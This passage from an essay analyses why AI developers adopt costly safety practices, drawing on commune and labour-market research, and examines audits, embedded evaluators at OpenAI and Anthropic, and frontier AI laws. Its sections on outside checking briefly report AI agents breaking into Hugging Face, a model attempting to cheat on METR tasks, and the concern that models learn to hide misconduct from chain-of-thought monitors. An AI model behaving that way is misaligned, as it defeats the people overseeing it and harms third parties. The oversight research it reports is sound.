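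George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton described another form of attachment, based on identity, in their 2005 account of organisations. In this account, employees who think of themselves as insiders feel worse when they fall short of what the organisation expects of a good member. They work hard for less financial reward, so an employer may gain by investing in their sense of belonging. A costly safety practice could strengthen that sense if it shows staff what sort of company they work for. In *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, Burbano found that gig workers felt closer to an employer after learning that it gave to charity, especially if they had felt distant from it before. The workers had sacrificed nothing, which suggests that an employer's conduct can affect workers' sense of identity even when effort justification does not apply.

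Attachment may also explain why some groups demand sacrifices that nobody can see. In *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis (2003) mostly treats rituals as hard-to-fake signs that show fellow members a person's commitment. Many religions also require private prayer, which can't show anyone else that commitment. Sosis argues that his model can account for this too, because repeating a ritual may strengthen the believer's own commitment and make later demands easier to meet.

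### Nineteenth-century communes

If demanding sacrifices from members helps a group cooperate, groups that demand more should last longer. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Communes are suitable for this test because their members work together, and a commune fails if too many of them shirk. Sosis and Bressler used historical records to count the constraints and rituals each commune imposed, across 22 categories including food taboos, limits on possessions, rules about sex and marriage, and restrictions on contact with outsiders. They then compared the count with how long the commune survived.

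In an earlier comparison, Sosis had found that secular communes could be up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in a given year. The new data suggested that costly requirements helped explain the difference. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones, and the more a religious commune imposed, the longer it tended to last, even after controlling for its population, income and founding year. Once Sosis and Bressler accounted for the number of requirements, whether a commune was religious no longer predicted its survival.

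Among secular communes, however, stricter ones did not last longer, which makes the finding harder to apply to a company. One interpretation is that a sacrifice holds people together only if they regard it as sacred, or at least as right in itself, and that otherwise they weigh it against the benefits. The experiment by Aimone and colleagues is evidence against this, since sacrifice raised contributions there without any shared belief. But the players made a few quick decisions with small sums, whereas commune members had to live with the rules for years. Staff who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may be more like members of religious communes than ordinary employees are.

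The comparison also can't show that the demands caused the survival. A commune that lasts for decades has more time to accumulate rules, and its members were probably cooperative to begin with. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, criticised earlier research on religion and commune survival for typically looking at only two variables at a time. It analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after accounting for other factors. A commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did affect survival. Because the study tested religion rather than the number of costly demands, it does not directly contradict Sosis and Bressler's finding about strict religious communes. But it weakens the broader claim that shared belief keeps such groups alive, and it suggests checking for other explanations,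 such as property, before crediting sacrifice.

### Employers that attract committed staff

Unlike communes, companies pay people, and economists have studied how pay and commitment interact. In a 2005 model, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak considered workers who care about an organisation's mission as well as their wages. When an employer and its workers share a mission, the employer can rely less on bonuses because the workers would put in effort anyway. In 2008, Kjell Arne Brekke and Karine Nyborg applied similar reasoning to companies that adopt expensive green production. If responsible people prefer to work for responsible companies and are less likely to shirk, a green company attracts better workers and can survive against cheaper rivals even if its customers don't care how it makes its products.

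This reasoning holds even if the employer isn't socially responsible itself. *Corporate Social Responsibility and workers' motivation at the industry equilibrium* (Hiller and Raffin, 2018) models companies that invest in social responsibility strategically, both to screen for responsible workers and to get more effort out of them.

Several field experiments have measured whether workers will accept less pay from a responsible employer. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two of them on websites where people bid for short jobs. In the first, 434 American workers stated the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. Those who read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the others asked for 15.8 cents. Using a regression, she estimated the reduction at about 12%, which was significant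 only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from previous employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. This would matter to AI developers, which compete hardest for the best researchers.

For the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs and received bids from 79 people. Applicants who read a message saying that the company aimed to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131. The estimated reduction in the regression was 44%, but a few very high bids from applicants who hadn't read the message inflated that figure. With controls for the applicants' characteristics, the gap was about $49, and it fell to $33 or $28 when Burbano excluded extreme bids. The message also promised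 customers an excellent service, so she couldn't be sure which part of it had influenced the applicants.

The company in the second experiment had only stated an intention, and applicants lowered their bids without any evidence that it had spent money on the community or the environment. If a statement is enough to make people accept lower pay, an employer has less reason to pay for the practice. But the workers were strangers doing short jobs, so they had little chance to find out whether the statement was true. Permanent staff have more time to notice if their employer doesn't do what it said.

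Burbano also asked workers in the first experiment how they had interpreted the message. Those who took the giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that workers were partly thinking about whether the employer would treat them fairly. Selfish people want fair treatment as much as idealists do, so a practice that attracts staff for this reason persuades them to join but does not screen out the uncommitted.

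*Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026) tested the idea more directly. In its model, responsible companies are more likely to support a worker who runs into unexpected trouble, so responsibility should matter more to workers when trouble is possible. The experiment varied whether workers might run into such trouble. Overall, the results did not fully support the theory. Only the men behaved as it predicted, and that pattern came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

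Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company and varied its job advertisements. Presenting the work as socially beneficial brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% rise in wages would have, and the people it attracted were more productive and did better work. But in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, an experiment with more than 3,000 workers, List and Momeni (2021) found that 20% more employees shirked their main duty when the employer introduced a socially responsible programme. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Staff who are proud of an AI developer's safety record could likewise become less careful in their own work.

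People also differ widely in how much they value a responsible employer. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, asked job-seekers in Brazil to rate realistic job postings, some of which mentioned environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Rauter (2025) reports in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* that the average job-seeker valued this information as much as 10% of average wages, and it generated about 60% as much interest as permission to work from home. Of the 18 benefits compared, it divided job-seekers most. Highly educated, white, and politically liberal or moderate people liked it best. A practice can therefore unite a workforce partly by attracting people who already resemble one another, and it may irritate employees who don't share the preference.

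### A worked example

A hypothetical developer employs 1,000 researchers, each of whom accepts $100,000 less a year because the company follows a certain safety practice. The practice costs $80 million a year but saves $100 million on pay, so the company is $20 million a year better off, even if no customer, investor or regulator ever hears of the practice.

An internal bond can in this way explain spending that outsiders cannot verify, but the example uses generous assumptions. If researchers valued the practice at 10% of their pay, the average in the Brazilian study, they would have to earn $1 million a year for the pay reduction to reach $100,000. The company should also count only the savings that depend on carrying out the practice. If a statement of good intentions alone would have saved $30,000 per researcher, carrying out the practice saves only another $70 million, which is less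 than it costs.

Researchers who accept the $100,000 pay cut must be getting something that they can get only by working at the company, such as pride in it, like-minded colleagues or confidence in its leaders. A safer model benefits everybody, so someone who wanted only a lower risk of accidents could work elsewhere on full pay. The company is unlikely to drop the practice because one researcher turns down a job.

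Staff can't easily justify confidence in their leaders from this practice alone. A company that cared nothing for safety would also spend $80 million to save $100 million, so staff can't tell from the spending which kind of company they work for. If the practice cost $130 million, an indifferent company would lose $30 million by adopting it, and only a company that valued it for other reasons would go ahead. Staff could draw that conclusion only if they knew roughly what the practice cost and how much pay their colleagues were giving up. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) makes the general point that when people are rewarded for a good deed, others doubt their motive. That doubt can be unfair, because a company that cares about safety will also be glad when a practice saves it money.

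The doubt can also reduce the saving. Suppose half the researchers accepted lower pay because they took the practice as proof that the leaders were sincere. If they then realize that an indifferent company would have done the same, and ask for normal pay, the company saves only $50 million and loses $30 million a year on the practice. The other half value the practice for itself, so they have no reason to change their minds.

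### How far the comparison with sects holds

Sect members who give up alcohol or wear odd clothes make the sacrifice personally and can end it by leaving. At an AI developer, the company normally pays for the chips and the testers, and staff bear part of that cost mainly through the company shares they own.

Losses on equity are a poor screen for commitment, because committed and indifferent employees with equal stakes lose the same amount. If staff own 15% of a company and an $80 million practice lowers its value by $80 million, they lose $12 million between them, or $12,000 each if 1,000 people hold equal stakes. An indifferent employee who leaves can usually keep any shares already earned, and so still bears part of the cost, while a new recruit with few shares bears almost none. Lower pay is closer to a religious sacrifice, because people accept it when they join and escape it when they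 leave. In the worked example, the researchers' lower pay more than covers the practice, so they in effect fund it. But unlike a burnt offering, which profits nobody, their sacrifice leaves $20 million for the shareholders, and staff who notice this may feel used.

The inconvenience of a safety practice affects staff more directly than its financial cost does. Researchers lose time to access controls and to waiting for approval to run experiments, and those who dislike safety work will probably resent this most. The inconvenience can screen out such people. In those who stay, it can also produce effort justification, the tendency to value something more because of the effort it took.

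A company also needs screening less than a church does, because managers can watch employees, reward good work and dismiss people who do little. But managers find it harder to judge whether a tester searched hard for a fault or a researcher reported an awkward result. Willing staff are most valuable in this kind of work, so a developer that depends on it has a practical reason to attract people who care. Whether AI researchers choose employers for their safety practices has to be judged from the evidence on hiring and resignations.

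Two of the three mechanisms are themselves forms of signalling. In screening, recruits show their commitment to the group by accepting its demands. In persuasion, leaders show their beliefs to followers. Both depend on the central condition of Spence's model, that the act must cost the insincere more than the sincere. Signals to outsiders and bonds among insiders therefore differ partly in their audience, and staff are better informed than outsiders about many practices. In the earlier example of a developer that could fake a practice, a claim distinguished committed developers from uncommitted ones only if the audience caught more than about 63% of false claims. Engineers who work with the monitoring system every day might well catch more than that even if outsiders catch far fewer, so the same practice could be informative to staff but not to outsiders.

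A safety practice can strengthen employees' attachment to a company without giving anyone new information. A researcher who has worked under strict access controls for two years may feel more loyal to the company because of them, even if she knew from the start exactly how sincere its leaders were.

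## What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to look for evidence of safety practices such as access controls, while researchers who work under those controls every day know they exist. Some practices leave much more evidence than others.

### From public documents to secret models

Published documents are the easiest to check. Anyone can keep a copy of a safety framework and compare it with the next version to see what the company promised and when the promise changed. But companies cut passages from some documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts were good. The public version lacked five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

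Outsiders can also check how released models behave. Anyone with an account can ask a model for dangerous instructions and see whether it refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. But developers adjust their products constantly, so a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. A refusal also doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards. To learn that, a tester needs a version that answers every request, which developers give only to selected assessors because it would be dangerous in general use.

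Test results are harder to check because a published score depends on details that the company may leave out. Outsiders would need the test questions, the exact version of the model, the settings, the full record of its answers, and to know whether the company left out bad results. Some of this material, such as questions about making weapons, is dangerous, and repeating the tests takes money and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

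Even a good test can be inconclusive. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. An outsider who saw only one of them would have a poor idea of what METR had found.

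Outsiders mostly learn about a company's security when it fails. A company that has never reported a theft may have good security, or it may have failed to notice a theft. Records of who can access the model weights and the results of a hired team's attempt to steal them would be better evidence, but publishing them would also help a real thief.

To check how a company allocates computing power, an assessor would need its records of which teams used which chips, and for what. Rivals who saw these records could learn which work the company is prioritizing. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. An assessor with access can still reach firm conclusions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which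 METR became confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. A pledge to reserve computing power for safety would be harder to judge, even with full records, because someone has to decide which research counts as safety research.

How a developer trains its models is hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence is in code, data and records of individual runs, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Unreleased models are even harder to check, because outsiders may not know they exist. METR's investigation identified three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026, and another from 2022. To check how staff use such models, an assessor would need a complete list of them, logs of what the models did, and the monitoring system's alerts. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March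 2026)*, developers gave METR their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they monitored them. But the developers supplied the information and approved what METR could disclose.

### One rule that outsiders cannot see

A developer gives up little by following the rule that automated graders must not read a model's chain of thought. It loses some training feedback and needs software to catch mistakes. Breaking the rule might even benefit the developer, since testers would find fewer alarming passages in the model's reasoning.

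An assessor with access to the company's internal records should be able to check whether it followed the rule. Every training run has code that determines what text each grader receives, and a developer can log those inputs and the scores. The code and logs together would show whether graders received the chain of thought. If the logs were incomplete, the assessor could compare attempts that ended in similar answers and check whether those with incriminating reasoning had received lower scores.

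The finished model is much weaker evidence. If its reasoning shows no misconduct, the model may be well behaved, or it may have learned to leave misconduct out of its reasoning. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR took as a reassuring sign about several of OpenAI's practices, including the rule on chains of thought. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks testing shortly before release can't rule that out, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems. This evidence that the rule was followed therefore gets weaker as models appear to behave better.

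The engineers who set up a company's training, or assessors who can see the same records, are best placed to confirm that it follows the rule. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, may soon be able to check this in part at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a pilot agreement under which OpenAI will show Apollo the results of reinforcement learning runs, along with the models' available reasoning and the rewards they received. The agreement covers only specified models and periods.

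Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at first missed the accidental breaches that the companies later disclosed, so outsiders have almost no chance of finding such mistakes. For this rule, the chance of detection (q in the earlier worked example) is close to zero unless a developer searches its own records and publishes what it finds. The two companies' disclosures are some evidence of good faith, because outsiders were unlikely to discover the lapses. The disclosures don't show whether other developers have searched their own records.

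### Levels of assurance

Other industries deal with confidential evidence by letting an auditor see it and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose the same for AI developers. Their auditors would check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, regulations and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released. This would require access to training processes, records of computing power, governance records and staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

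Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

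Audits at the levels available now can expose careless work and honest mistakes more reliably than fraud. If a company left a training run off the list it gave the auditors, they might never find out. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would probably get more work if developers accepted the proposal. The scheme is still worth considering, but an independent check on the auditors would help, and the proposal recommends creating one.

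### Two verdicts on different terms

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR received additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which might be dangerous too.

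METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. After Anthropic prepared changes to the report, METR published a second review but advised readers to use the first. The public could therefore see what METR had thought before Anthropic corrected the report.

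METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following month had stricter terms. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR said that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

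OpenAI required assessors of more than one model to submit publications for written approval, according to contract extracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also treated the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

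If a company must approve what its assessors publish, a favourable report is harder to interpret, even if the company never withholds approval. Readers can't tell whether the assessors found nothing wrong or found something and could not publish it. Assessors also have reason to stay on good terms with the companies. NPR quotes a METR disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize a cordial relationship". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

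### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer and can see some or all of what its staff can. OpenAI tried versions of this in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's monitoring system.

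On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that day that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Neither pledge settled who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on those questions, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted each developer to use several evaluators who had no other significant business with it. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and protection from lawsuits and other retaliation over unflattering findings. They should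 control what they wrote, and companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

The consulting firm Accenture, one of Anthropic's first partners, already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other businesses. NPR pointed out this potential conflict of interest, which the companies' press releases did not address.

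Negotiations with evaluators continued into October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR could publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR could publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

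Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on risks from misaligned models. METR's other employees, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the team's work.

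OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess the company's monitoring. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

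Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

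| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Pilot at OpenAI, July–August 2026: one researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
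| METR at Anthropic, October 2026: six people | Similar to the company's risk teams, except for customer data, privileged material and model architecture | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026: six people for four months | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may redact evidence but not unfavourable findings as such; statements by staff need attestation or independent support |

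### Do the terms match the pledge?

Several safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms gave assessors much less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had dismissed him some weeks earlier, saying he had mishandled sensitive information, which he disputes. Mowshowitz also thought the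 terms did not meet the pledge, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and was glad the work was happening at all.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. This answers the complaint that assessors can talk only to a fixed list of people, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing. Such an employee may be the best source of information about a practice that leaves few records. The critics are right that this access isn't "employee-like" in the plain sense of the term.

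Anthropic's arrangement drew a different criticism from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of experience, and that a six-person team would spend most of its time keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

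Six people can learn a lot about a large company if they can choose what to examine. Suppose a fault affects one training run in 20. A team that checks 60 runs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run. If the fault affects one run in 1,000, the chance is only about 6%. A small team will probably find a common fault but miss a rare one, even if the rare one is more dangerous. These odds don't apply if the company chooses which runs the team sees. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run.

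### The first findings

The earliest published findings came from METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI, which began before the autumn agreements. The evaluators reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. Outsiders now have good evidence that the monitoring system existed and had faults. They have only OpenAI's word that it fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, because the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

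In an investigation of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions but redacted much of the evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

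The report shows that Anthropic will allow METR to publish a worrying conclusion. But Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like a company whose progress has doubled in speed. A finding that Anthropic had neglected a safeguard would be a harder test of whether it lets METR publish unfavorable conclusions.

### Is letting evaluators in a costly signal?

Any developer that lets in outside evaluators spends staff time and risks leaking secrets, but a careless developer has more to fear from what the evaluators might find.

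Suppose a developer gains public trust worth 60 by admitting evaluators and spends 20 to admit them (these numbers are invented). A careful developer gains 40 overall. A careless developer has a fault and would lose 150 if the public heard about it. If the evaluators have a 50% chance of finding and publishing the fault, the careless developer loses 75 on average and ends up 35 worse off, so it keeps them out. But if it can redact half of such findings, its average loss falls to 37.5 and it gains 2.5 by letting them in. Letting evaluators look at only half of the company has the same effect. Both kinds of developer then admit evaluators, so the public can't tell from the invitation which developer is careful.

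The terms on which a company gives outside evaluators access are more informative than its pledges. Altman could match Amodei's promise within hours because it required him to give up almost nothing. Giving up a veto over publication, as Anthropic did for METR, would be much riskier for a company with something to hide. But a company that insists on redactions may only be protecting its trade secrets, so a restriction isn't necessarily a sign of guilt.

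Inviting outside evaluators is weaker evidence that a developer is careful when the developer is under political pressure to do so. OpenAI wrote that its assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. If every developer feels obliged to admit evaluators, outsiders can identify the careful companies only by what the evaluators find.

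Embedded evaluation fits the signalling explanation better than most safety practices do, because a company that only wanted to unite its staff would have little reason to show outsiders its secrets. But some employees also cared about the practice. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn wrote to its safety leaders urging them to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

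## Other motives, and what would tell the explanations apart

A developer can adopt a costly practice for reasons that have little to do with signalling or with bonds among its staff. For example, bringing in outside evaluators might reassure regulators or please OpenAI's safety researchers, but the evaluators might also find faults that would otherwise have cost the company money.

### Belief in the danger

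Leaders may pay for safety practices because they think their models could cause a catastrophe. That belief is a reason to fund a safeguard even if nobody else will ever hear of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development.

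Statements and signatures take little effort, so they are weak evidence of how much money or effort a company will put into safety. OpenAI's search for hidden breaches of its own rule on chains of thought is better evidence.

A leader can believe AI is dangerous and still spend too little on safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. Underspending therefore does not prove that a company's warnings are insincere.

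### Products, losses and customers

Many safety practices also protect the business. An agent that ignores its user's limits is both dangerous and a poor product. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so preventing another one would save the company money even if it cared nothing for the victims. This motive is stronger when the harm would fall on the company or its users than when it would fall mostly on strangers, as it would if someone used a model to make a weapon.

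Business customers and insurers may also demand precautions. A bank might want evidence that a model won't leak its clients' data, and an insurer might ask about monitoring before it covers a developer. Both can require answers in confidence, so a practice that the public can't see may still be a signal to this small private audience.

Such contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how much they influence developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists how users' trust affects risky AI races as an open question. Customer demand should at least make developers more careful with the models that customers buy, but it does not explain well why a company would monitor an unreleased model that only its own staff use.

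### Imitation

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures, such as departments and written procedures, because society regards them as proper. A school with the expected offices and certificates looks legitimate, which helps it attract support whether or not the offices improve the teaching. When the formal procedures would get in the way of the work, the organisation lets staff carry on as they think best, and managers avoid inspecting them too closely.

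A safety framework could work like this without anyone intending to deceive. A new developer might publish one because serious AI companies have one, give it to a policy team, and leave the engineers' routines unchanged.

METR's comparison showed that the frameworks resemble one another, and California law now encourages this by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". But the similarity is only weak evidence that companies copy each other to look normal, because they may also copy an idea that works. Imitation also explains inexpensive documents better than heavy spending, since a company that only wants to look normal has little reason to pay for extensive monitoring that its peers can't see.

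### Laws that turn promises into duties

A company may follow a practice because the law requires it, or because it hopes that acting voluntarily will persuade legislators not to regulate it. Legal duty cannot explain why developers first wrote safety frameworks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

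Companies that adopted a practice to forestall a law should oppose a bill that makes it compulsory. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act after negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Technology companies lobbied fiercely over Illinois's bill, SB 315, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. This is evidence that the two were not mainly trying to avoid regulation in 2026, though they may have been earlier. It doesn't establish that they were sincere, since a company that already pays for a practice benefits when the law makes its rivals pay too.

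SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires the most from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The state opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

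The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining companies a year later.

The US Congress could still override the state laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Industry and state representatives were still arguing about the issue on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,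 2026).

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover effectively every major developer in the world. Once all of them must publish a framework, publication shows only that a company is obeying the law. Outsiders can still learn something from practices that go beyond the legal minimum and from how precise a framework is.

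SB 53 lets a company choose what its framework promises and then penalises it for failing to comply, so outsiders can now learn more from how precise those promises are. A developer that promises to stop training when a model reaches a certain test score takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". A careless company has more reason than before to avoid the precise promise, but a careful company's lawyers may advise against it too. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, so a company can make the audit easier to pass by setting undemanding ones.

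SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This should make the remaining voluntary claims more believable, since a company can no longer lie about them without breaking the law. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which legislators had reduced from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company in the top revenue class, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A lawsuit could do much more damage if it exposed internal records or drove away customers.

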